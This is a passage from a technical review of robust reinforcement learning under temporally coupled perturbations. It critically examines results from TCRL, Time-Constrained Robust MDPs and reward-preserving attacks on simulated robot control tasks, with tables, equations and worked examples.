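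All the agents used PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that learns during training how heavily to penalise safety costs. One agent had no defense, and another trained with random noise. A third trained against an independent attacker that tries to maximise the safety cost at each step. The table shows the average safety cost (lower is better) of three of the agents under this cost attack and under the coupled attack.

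| Task | No defense: cost attack | No defense: coupled attack | Trained on cost attack: cost attack | Trained on cost attack: coupled attack | TCRL: cost attack | TCRL: coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 76.36 | 75.44 | 8.58 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | 10.59 | 241.54 | 4.58 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 25.58 | 2.72 | 2.74 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 2.38 |
| Car-Run | 282 | 30.78 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

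Under the coupled attack, the cost of the agent trained on the cost attack tripled on one Ball task and rose more than sixfold on the other, but hardly changed on the Car tasks. Against the undefended agent, the coupled attack did far more harm than the cost attack on Ball-Run, slightly less on Ball-Circle, and far less on both Car tasks, so it wasn't generally the stronger attack.

The Car-Circle result is weak evidence about coupling, because both attacks made the agent trained on the cost attack safer. They lowered its safety cost below the 3.70 it had without an attack.

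The increases on the Ball tasks have several possible causes besides coupling. The cost attacker tries only to raise the safety cost, while the coupled attacker tries to both raise the cost and lower the reward. The agent had also trained against the cost attacker and may have learned to resist that attack. And the coupling limit grows during the episode, so the attacker may be independent for much of it. To isolate coupling, Xu and colleagues would have to test two attackers with the same objective, one with the coupling limit and one without, on an agent that had trained against neither.

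Imperfect search also affects these results. On Ball-Run, the coupled attacker raised the safety cost to 29.32, while the independent cost attacker reached only 4.58. Because all the attackers obey the same per-step bound, the independent one could have done at least as much harm. The agent seemed robust to independent attacks partly because the attack it had trained on failed to find more harmful perturbations.

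Xu and colleagues report that TCRL reduces safety cost under the coupled attack by up to 19,078%. A cost can't fall by more than 100%, but they divide the difference by TCRL's cost instead of the baseline's. Compared with the agent trained on the cost attack, TCRL's cost under the coupled attack was lower by 85% on Ball-Circle, 95% on Ball-Run, 15% on Car-Circle and 50% on Car-Run, where the absolute difference was only 0.18.

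TCRL's advantage disappears under the cost attack, where in all four tasks it had a higher safety cost than the agent trained on that attack. Since the per-step bound permits every attack in the study, the fairest comparison uses the highest cost that any of them caused, including the other two, random noise and an attack that tries to change the agent's choice of action as much as possible. TCRL's highest cost was lower than the other agent's on Ball-Circle (15.56 against 25.32) and Ball-Run (6.62 against 29.32), but higher on Car-Circle (7.58 against 5.38) and Car-Run (0.72 against 0.44).

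Xu and colleagues also tested TCRL with parts removed. Without the constraint on worst-case cost, the safety cost under the coupled attack rose to 17.54 on Ball-Circle, 27.60 on Ball-Run, 4.75 on Car-Circle and 20.52 on Car-Run. This is good evidence that the constraint helps against this attack, although the formula for training it has a minimum where it should have a maximum. Without the two constraints on rewards, the agent earned between 8% and 29% less under attack, but its safety cost fell to zero on Ball-Circle and Car-Run.

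### More reward under attack than without one

TCRL earned more reward under the coupled attack than without it in all four tasks, which is odd because the attack is supposed to lower the agent's reward.

| Task | TCRL: no attack | TCRL: coupled attack | Trained on cost attack: no attack | Trained on cost attack: coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 669 | 709 | 559 | 522 |
| Ball-Run | 1032 | 1155 | 1008 | 962 |
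| Car-Circle | 161 | 177 | 154 | 116 |
| Car-Run | 760 | 900 | 762 | 598 |

Xu and colleagues attribute this to TCRL's focus on safety. They argue that TCRL gives up some reward to keep its costs low when there is no attack, and that this caution helps it under attack. That could explain why TCRL loses less reward than other agents, but not why its reward would increase under an attack designed to reduce it.

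A likelier explanation is that the attack made TCRL less cautious. In these tasks, risky behavior often increases reward. An agent in a Run task, for example, can earn more reward by going faster, even if it breaks the speed limit. The cost attack encourages risky behavior without regard to reward, and it raised the reward in 15 of the 16 combinations of agent and task. On Ball-Run, TCRL earned almost the same reward under the cost attack (1154.83) as under the coupled attack (1154.93).

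Whatever the mechanism, the coupled attack failed by its own standard. At each step, the attacker chooses from the set $\Omega(s)$ of actions that it could trigger, and picks

$$\arg\min_{a \in \Omega(s)} \bigl[ Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_c(s,a) \bigr], \qquad \lambda < 1,$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the agent's own estimates of future reward and safety cost. The attacker wants the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost to be as low as possible. On Car-Run, TCRL without an attack had a reward of 760 and no cost, which gives the attacker a score of 760. Under the coupled attack, the reward was 900 and the cost 0.18, so the score was above 899 for any permitted $\lambda$. The attacker would have done better to leave every observation unchanged, which both the per-step bound and the coupling limit allow.

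The same is true of the other three tasks. The estimates in the formula discount later rewards, while the table shows totals for whole episodes, but this difference is unlikely to account for an 18% increase. The increase on Ball-Circle is small compared with the variation between episodes and might be partly due to chance.

The attack may have failed because it picks the action that would have the worst estimated consequences if the agent behaved normally afterwards, even though the attack continues. Its estimates may also be wrong. Xu and colleagues build the attacker from their worst-case cost network, and if they trained that network with the minimum in their formula, it would underestimate the harm from later attacks. The attacker could then fail to pick the most dangerous actions.

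TCRL's low safety costs under the coupled attack are therefore weak evidence of robustness. A better test would be to train a new attacker against the finished TCRL agent, as Liang and colleagues did for each of their agents, and at least check that it does more harm than no attack.

### Replications

No other group appears to have published a replication of either study. A 2023 workshop abstract, *Adapting Robust Reinforcement Learning to Handle Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, reports that GRAD has significant advantages over other methods under both kinds of attack. It describes an earlier stage of the same project and gives no numbers, so it isn't independent support.

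TCRL's tests don't replicate GRAD's. Xu and colleagues used different tasks and a different attacker, and they did not compare TCRL with GRAD, WocaR or PA-ATLA.

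## Whether coupled disturbances are more realistic and lead to less cautious agents

Supporters of coupled attacks claim that real disturbances persist, and that agents perform better if their designers assume this during training. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a miscalibrated sensor has a persistent error, but assuming persistence makes no difference if a constant error is already the worst attack on the machine, as it is for the cart that corrects a tenth of its distance.

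### How sensor errors change

Engineers commonly describe the error of a sensor such as a gyroscope as a sum of three parts:

$$p_t = b + d_t + n_t.$$

The bias $b$ comes from imperfect calibration and stays the same throughout a run. The drift $d_t$ changes slowly, for example as the sensor warms up. The noise $n_t$ is new at every reading. The bias and drift fit the idea of a coupled disturbance, but the noise does not.

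Suppose the balancing robot's tilt sensor has a bias of up to 0.07 radians, noise of up to 0.03 and no drift, so the total error stays within the usual bound of 0.1. The noise can change the error by 0.06 between readings, so the coupling limit $\bar\epsilon$ must be at least 0.06, three times the value in the earlier examples. An attacker with that limit can swing the error from +0.1 to −0.1 in four steps, although the sensor's real bias is constant. Two bounds, one on a constant offset and one on fresh noise, describe this sensor better than any single value of $\bar\epsilon$. A simulator can reproduce the sensor's error by drawing the offset once per episode and the noise at every step.

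Some errors also jump. A satellite positioning signal that reflects off a building can shift the reported position at once.

A designer would fit $\bar\epsilon$ to a real sensor by recording its readings alongside those of a more accurate instrument, at the robot's sampling rate, and measuring how much the error changes between readings. Liang and colleagues instead chose their limit by training attackers, and *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, which limits how fast a robot's physics can change, gives no measurements to support its limits. The case for realism rests mostly on examples. Liang and colleagues mention wind, *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* a rod that wears down and traffic in a busy town, and *Active Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Under Temporally Coupled Perturbations* (2025) wind and ocean currents. These are plausible examples of gradual change, but none is a sensor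 error.

### Physics that changes slowly

The best evidence on caution comes from attacks on the environment's dynamics. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, a vector $\psi$ holds uncertain physical parameters, such as the mass and length of a pendulum. The attacker may change them by a limited amount per step:

$$\lVert \psi_{t+1} - \psi_t \rVert \le L.$$

Earlier robust training methods let the attacker set the parameters to any value in their range at every step, so a pendulum could be heavy at one step and light at the next. The paper argues that this training prepares agents for situations that may never occur.

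As with coupled observation attacks, adding the attacker's last choice to the state gives a Bellman equation. If the agent can see $\psi$, it is

$$v(s,\psi) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\lVert b \rVert \le L} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Bigl[ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_{\psi+b}(s,a)}\, v(s', \psi+b) \Bigr],$$

where $b$ is the attacker's change to the parameters. The paper proves that repeated updates converge to a single solution. It then trains three versions of the agent:

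- **Oracle-TC** sees the state and the true parameters, which a real robot may have no way to measure.
- **Stacked-TC** sees the state, the previous state and the previous action. A heavy robot accelerates less under the same torque, so these inputs contain clues about the parameters.
- **Vanilla TC** sees only the current state.

The convergence proof covers only Oracle-TC. For the other two, another theorem bounds how fast the worst-case return can change over time, but the bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, and transition probabilities that change by at most 0.001 in total per step, it allows a change of 9.9 per step, enough for the return to fall from its maximum of 100 to 0 in about ten steps.

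### Results against a slow attacker

The experiments use five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters, such as ground friction and torso mass. The paper scales each parameter's range to run from 0 to 1 and trains with $L = 0.001$, so the attacker needs all 1,000 steps of an episode to move one parameter across its range. An observation attacker with a coupling limit of $\epsilon/5$ needs only ten steps to fully reverse its perturbation.

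After training, the researchers froze each agent and trained a new attacker against it for 5 million steps with the same limit. The table gives average returns over ten random seeds. TD3 is a standard algorithm without robust training. Domain randomization trains the agent on randomly drawn parameters to maximize its average return. M2TD3 is a robust version of TD3 that trains for the worst parameters, and the three TC agents build on it.

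| Agent | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid standing up | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2259 | 1808 | 777 | 104,877 | 1893 |
| Domain randomization | 7247 | 4986 | 1642 | 109,618 | 4380 |
| M2TD3 | 5622 | 3671 | 1120 | 102,839 | 4078 |
| Vanilla TC | 7181 | 6516 | 2511 | 129,183 | 4964 |
| Stacked-TC | 6502 | 6377 | 3047 | 85,524 | 5724 |
| Oracle-TC | 7268 | 7507 | 3386 | 114,411 | 5344 |

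Vanilla TC's return was between 22% (Walker) and 124% (Hopper) higher than M2TD3's. The paper describes an improvement of up to 2.9 times, which it calculates by dividing each agent's gain over TD3 by M2TD3's gain over TD3 and averaging over the five tasks, so the figure isn't a ratio of returns. M2TD3 gained little over TD3 on Hopper, which raises vanilla TC's score there to 5.16. On the standing task, M2TD3 has a lower raw return than TD3 but a normalized score of +1, so the raw and normalized results don't agree.

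The extra information Stacked-TC receives didn't always help. It did better than vanilla TC on Hopper and Walker, but on the standing task it did worse than even TD3.

### Results without the slow attacker

The paper also reports tests of the agents on a grid of 1,000 parameter combinations, each held fixed for a whole episode. The table shows the return for the worst combination and the average return over all 1,000.

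| Task | M2TD3: worst | Vanilla TC: worst | M2TD3: average | Vanilla TC: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2323 | −271 | 5577 | 7367 |
| HalfCheetah | 2032 | 3287 | 4001 | 8468 |
| Hopper | 274 | 333 | 1193 | 2757 |
| Humanoid standing up | 71,901 | 73,428 | 109,598 | 130,305 |
| Walker | 2214 | 2604 | 4311 | 5071 |

Vanilla TC had a higher average than M2TD3 on every task. Its worst case was also higher on four tasks, though on Hopper and the standing task the gap was small compared with the variation between seeds. On Ant, Vanilla TC lost all its return in the worst case, while M2TD3 still had a return of 2323.

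In another test, the parameters changed at random by up to 0.1 per step, a hundred times the training limit. On Hopper, M2TD3 scored 1018, vanilla TC 2157 and plain TD3 1944. TD3, which has no robust training, scored nearly twice as much as M2TD3, which is trained for the worst parameters. This is good evidence that robust training can make an agent too cautious. But on Walker, M2TD3 scored 4176 and TD3 only 2860, so the same kind of caution helped there.

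The paper gives no results for a trained attacker that can set the parameters freely at every step, which is the attack M2TD3 prepares for. It therefore doesn't show how much protection the TC agents give up. The paper argues that a rate limit need not exclude the best policies for the original problem, but the argument assumes a rectangular uncertainty set. An unknown torso mass, like an unknown payload, links the states, which breaks this assumption.

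### Whether the rate limit explains the gains

The slow attack seems mild. Vanilla TC's return on Ant was 7181 under the slow attack, close to its average of 7367 over fixed parameters and far above its worst case of −271. An attacker that chose the starting parameters could begin at the worst combination and stay there, so either the attacker had no control over the start or its training missed this attack. The paper reports that the attackers' training curves leveled off, but a level curve can also mean that the attacker is stuck. If the start was random, the attacker could move only a short way from it before much of the episode was over, so the test mostly measured average performance.

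Domain randomization is a useful comparison because it has no attacker. The paper also applied the rate limit to RARL, an older method that trains an agent against an adversary. The resulting agent had an average normalized score of 1.46, compared with 1.47 for domain randomization. When the attacker is this slow, training may come close to domain randomization, in which the parameters are random but don't change during an episode. The M2TD3 version, Vanilla TC, did gain something more, since it did better than domain randomization on four tasks and about equally well on Ant.

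The rate limit may not be the source of that gain. For simplicity, the TC version of M2TD3 replaced the original's set of candidate worst-case parameters, and the mechanism for resetting them, with a single adversary network. If this adversary was worse at finding harmful parameters, the agent would have become less cautious even without a rate limit. Training the simplified version with $L$ large enough not to constrain the adversary could separate the two effects.

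The same problem affects the comparison between agents that see the true parameters. With the rate limit, the M2TD3-based agent earned between 17% and 173% more on four tasks and 2% less on the standing task. Because those agents had the same information, the difference must come from their training, which differed in more than the rate limit.

### Detecting the disturbance

*Active Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Under Temporally Coupled Perturbations* uses persistence more directly. Its attacker perturbs the agent's actions at a bounded rate, and the agent has a diagnostic module that tries to detect these perturbations in unseen environments. The two train against each other to improve the agent's worst-case performance. The paper reports that the method outperforms baselines on several continuous control tasks.

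Such a module can help if the disturbance it identifies will still be there a few steps later. A robot can lean into a steady side wind, but knowing the wind's last direction is of little use if it changes unpredictably at every step. The benefit should therefore depend on how slowly the disturbance changes compared with how quickly the module can recognise it.

### What carries over to observations

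Both methods address disturbances to the dynamics, so their results don't show how well an agent resists false observations. Adding the attacker's last choice to the state also works for observation attacks. The general reason to expect less caution applies there too, since a slow attacker has fewer options.

Estimating the disturbance carries over only in part to observation attacks. When the physics changes, the agent still sees its true state, and the change shows in how the robot moves. But an agent that receives false observations may be unable to tell a sensor error from a real difference in its position.

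Take a machine whose state follows $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t$, and a sensor with a constant error $p$, so that the agent sees $y_t = s_t + p$. An agent that knows $A$ and $B$ can compare each reading with the one it would predict from the last:

$$y_{t+1} - A y_t - B a_t = (I - A)\,p.$$

If the matrix $I - A$ is invertible, the agent can solve for the error. For the cart that follows a line, $A = 1$, because the cart stays where it is unless it acts. The right-hand side is then zero, so the agent cannot determine the offset, however much history it remembers.

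The balancing robot is different because gravity acts on its true lean. For a one-metre pendulum read a hundred times a second, a constant tilt error of 0.1 radians makes the predicted angular speed wrong by about 0.01 radians per second at every step. This discrepancy is small, but an agent can detect it by averaging over many steps, and a coupling limit helps by keeping the error from changing much over those steps. An attacker who can also falsify the angular speed can hide the discrepancy by making the error grow as a real lean would.

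### Choosing once or at every step

Theorists often call whoever picks the uncertain part of a model "nature". What an agent can learn depends on whether nature picks once or repeatedly. Grand-Clément illustrates this with a game in which one of two actions leads to a good state, worth 1, and the other to a bad state, worth 0. Nature decides which action leads to the good state, and both states lead back to the start.

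If nature decides once, the agent can try an action, see the result and choose correctly from then on. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this guarantees an expected return of 49.3, out of a maximum of 49.7. If nature can decide again on every visit, the agent learns nothing useful from past results, and it can guarantee an expected return of at most 24.9, by tossing a coin each time.

The same distinction applies when an agent has only unreliable observations. The "sticky" adversary in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* can choose its distortion only once, so earlier readings can help an agent learn the distortion. If the adversary can change the distortion freely, earlier readings may still help the agent infer the true state, but not predict the next distortion. A coupled attacker falls between these two adversaries.

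The effect of linking states also depends on what nature sees before it chooses. Grand-Clément proves that the links have no effect if nature chooses anew at each step after seeing the state. An unknown payload links the robot's states, but if nature can change the payload at every step after seeing the lean, it can use a heavy payload for every left lean and a light one for every right lean, as if the states were not linked.

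Links do matter if nature has to choose before it sees the current state. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. Nature sends the agent to the first state with probability $\lambda_t$, whichever state it is in. If nature alternates $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1, the agent changes state at every step and earns nothing. If nature has to keep $\lambda$ fixed, the agent earns about 0.5 per step.

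A rate limit fills in the values between these two. If $\lambda$ can change by at most $L$ per step and $x_t = \lambda_t - \tfrac12$, the expected reward at any step after the first is

$$\lambda_{t-1}\lambda_t + (1-\lambda_{t-1})(1-\lambda_t) = \tfrac12 + 2x_{t-1}x_t \;\ge\; \tfrac12\bigl(1 - L^2\bigr).$$

The inequality holds because $4x_{t-1}x_t$ is never less than $-(x_t - x_{t-1})^2$. With $L = 0.1$, the agent still earns at least 0.495 per step. In this game, a slowly changing nature is hardly more harmful than a fixed one, and a designer who prepared for sudden changes would be far too pessimistic.

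### Links that don't reduce caution

Linking uncertainties can make the worst case milder, though it does not always do so. Goyal and Grand-Clement proposed a factor model partly for this reason. Every transition distribution in their model is a mixture of a few shared distributions, called factors. The mixing weights are known but the factors are uncertain, so a change in one factor can affect many states. In their experiments, the resulting policy did better than one designed for separate uncertainty in each state, both in the worst case and without any disturbance.

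Grand-Clément's later notes qualify this conclusion. If nature can choose each factor separately and rewards don't depend on the next state, the factor model has the same worst case as a model with the same options for each state and action but no links between them. Nature does the most harm by picking the version of each factor that leads to the lowest expected future value. That version is the same in every state, so having to use it everywhere doesn't reduce the harm nature can do.

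Goyal and Grand-Clement's rewards don't depend on the next state, so the links can't have made their policies less cautious. The unlinked model in their comparison must have allowed nature more harmful options within individual states. When rewards depend on the next state, the links can matter, but Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst case is then NP-hard, even with a single factor.

The "lightning does not strike twice" model instead limits how many parameters nature can move away from their expected values. This is reasonable when the errors have separate causes. If each of 20 independent estimates has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, there is only about a 0.3% chance that five or more are. Like a budget for a whole episode, this model limits how much can go wrong but allows errors to change quickly.

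### Reward-preserving attacks

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published in January 2026, tries to reduce caution by adjusting the strength of the attack instead of its rate of change. It criticizes limits on change over time because they don't adapt to the agent's situation. Its main example is a robot crossing a narrow bridge. The robot can recover from almost any false observation on open ground, but the same attack may make crossing the bridge impossible. The robot then learns nothing from training there, or learns never to cross.

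The method therefore requires that the task remain worth doing. Let $Q$ be the value of an action for the best agent without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ its value under the strongest permitted attack, and $Q_\xi$ its value under attack $\xi$ for an agent adapted to that attack. The attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if

$$Q_\xi(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(Q(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\bigr).$$

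If an action is worth 100 normally and 20 in the worst case, an attack with $\alpha = 0.6$ must still allow a value of at least 68.

$\alpha$ determines how much reward the agent should give up for safety. The fast policy for the cart with the tall load earns 10 normally and 1 under the worst independent attack, while the slow policy always earns 6. If attacks push each value down to the permitted minimum, the fast policy is worth $1 + 9\alpha$ and the slow one 6, so the cart should be fast when $\alpha$ is above 0.56 and slow when it is below. The designer has to choose $\alpha$ by preference, whereas $\bar\epsilon$ can in principle be set from sensor measurements.

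In practice, nobody knows the best agent for every attack, so the method substitutes a slightly outdated copy of the agent being trained. A network estimates how much return this copy would keep at each attack strength. The method finds the largest strength at which the copy keeps enough return, then uses it to set the range from which it draws the actual strength. An existing gradient-based attack determines the direction of the disturbance.

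The paper tested observation attacks on HalfCheetah with three random seeds. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength resisted that strength but did worse against much weaker or stronger attacks. Training against random strengths gave broader protection. The reward-preserving agent with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better than both at every strength tested and also kept a higher return without an attack. This result is promising, but it comes from one task, and the main comparison doesn't include training against coupled attackers, so it doesn't show which remedy works better.

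The method restricts attacks during training so that the agent can learn, and researchers can still test the finished agent under the ordinary per-step bound. The restriction isn't meant to describe real attackers, who have no reason to leave a robot 60% of its reward.

### Attackers who can move quickly

One argument for keeping the per-step bound is that a deliberate attacker can change the error abruptly, even if natural errors change slowly. For example, Fan and colleagues' attack on a physical mobile robot could reverse the error at any control step.

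This reply is strongest when failure carries a large penalty. Suppose the cart faces an attacker who reverses the error suddenly in a fraction $q$ of its episodes and uses only slow errors in the rest. The fast policy earns $10 - 9q$ on average, so it does better than the slow policy when $q$ is below 44%. If a toppled load also reduces the reward by 100, the threshold falls to about 4%. The fraction $q$ may also rise, because an attacker who learns that a company uses the fast policy has a reason to use sudden reversals.

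But the designer has to choose between a fast cart and a safe one partly because there are only two policies to choose from. A third policy could be fast when the reading is at most 0.15 metres and slow when it is larger. The load would then never topple, because the fast mode shifts the cart by at most 0.15 metres and the slow mode by at most 0.12. After a slow step, the cart is within 0.04 metres of the line, so the next reading can't exceed 0.14. An attacker can therefore force at most every second step to be slow.

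| Policy | Worst coupled attack ($\bar\epsilon = 0.02$) | Worst independent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 |
| Slow | 6 | 6 |
| Fast unless the reading exceeds 0.15 | 10 | 8 |

The third policy is at least as good as the other two under both kinds of attack, and the designer doesn't need to know $\bar\epsilon$ to use it. Not every task has such a policy. But when an agent trained for independent attacks is overcautious, the cause may be that training failed to find a better policy, rather than the per-step bound itself.
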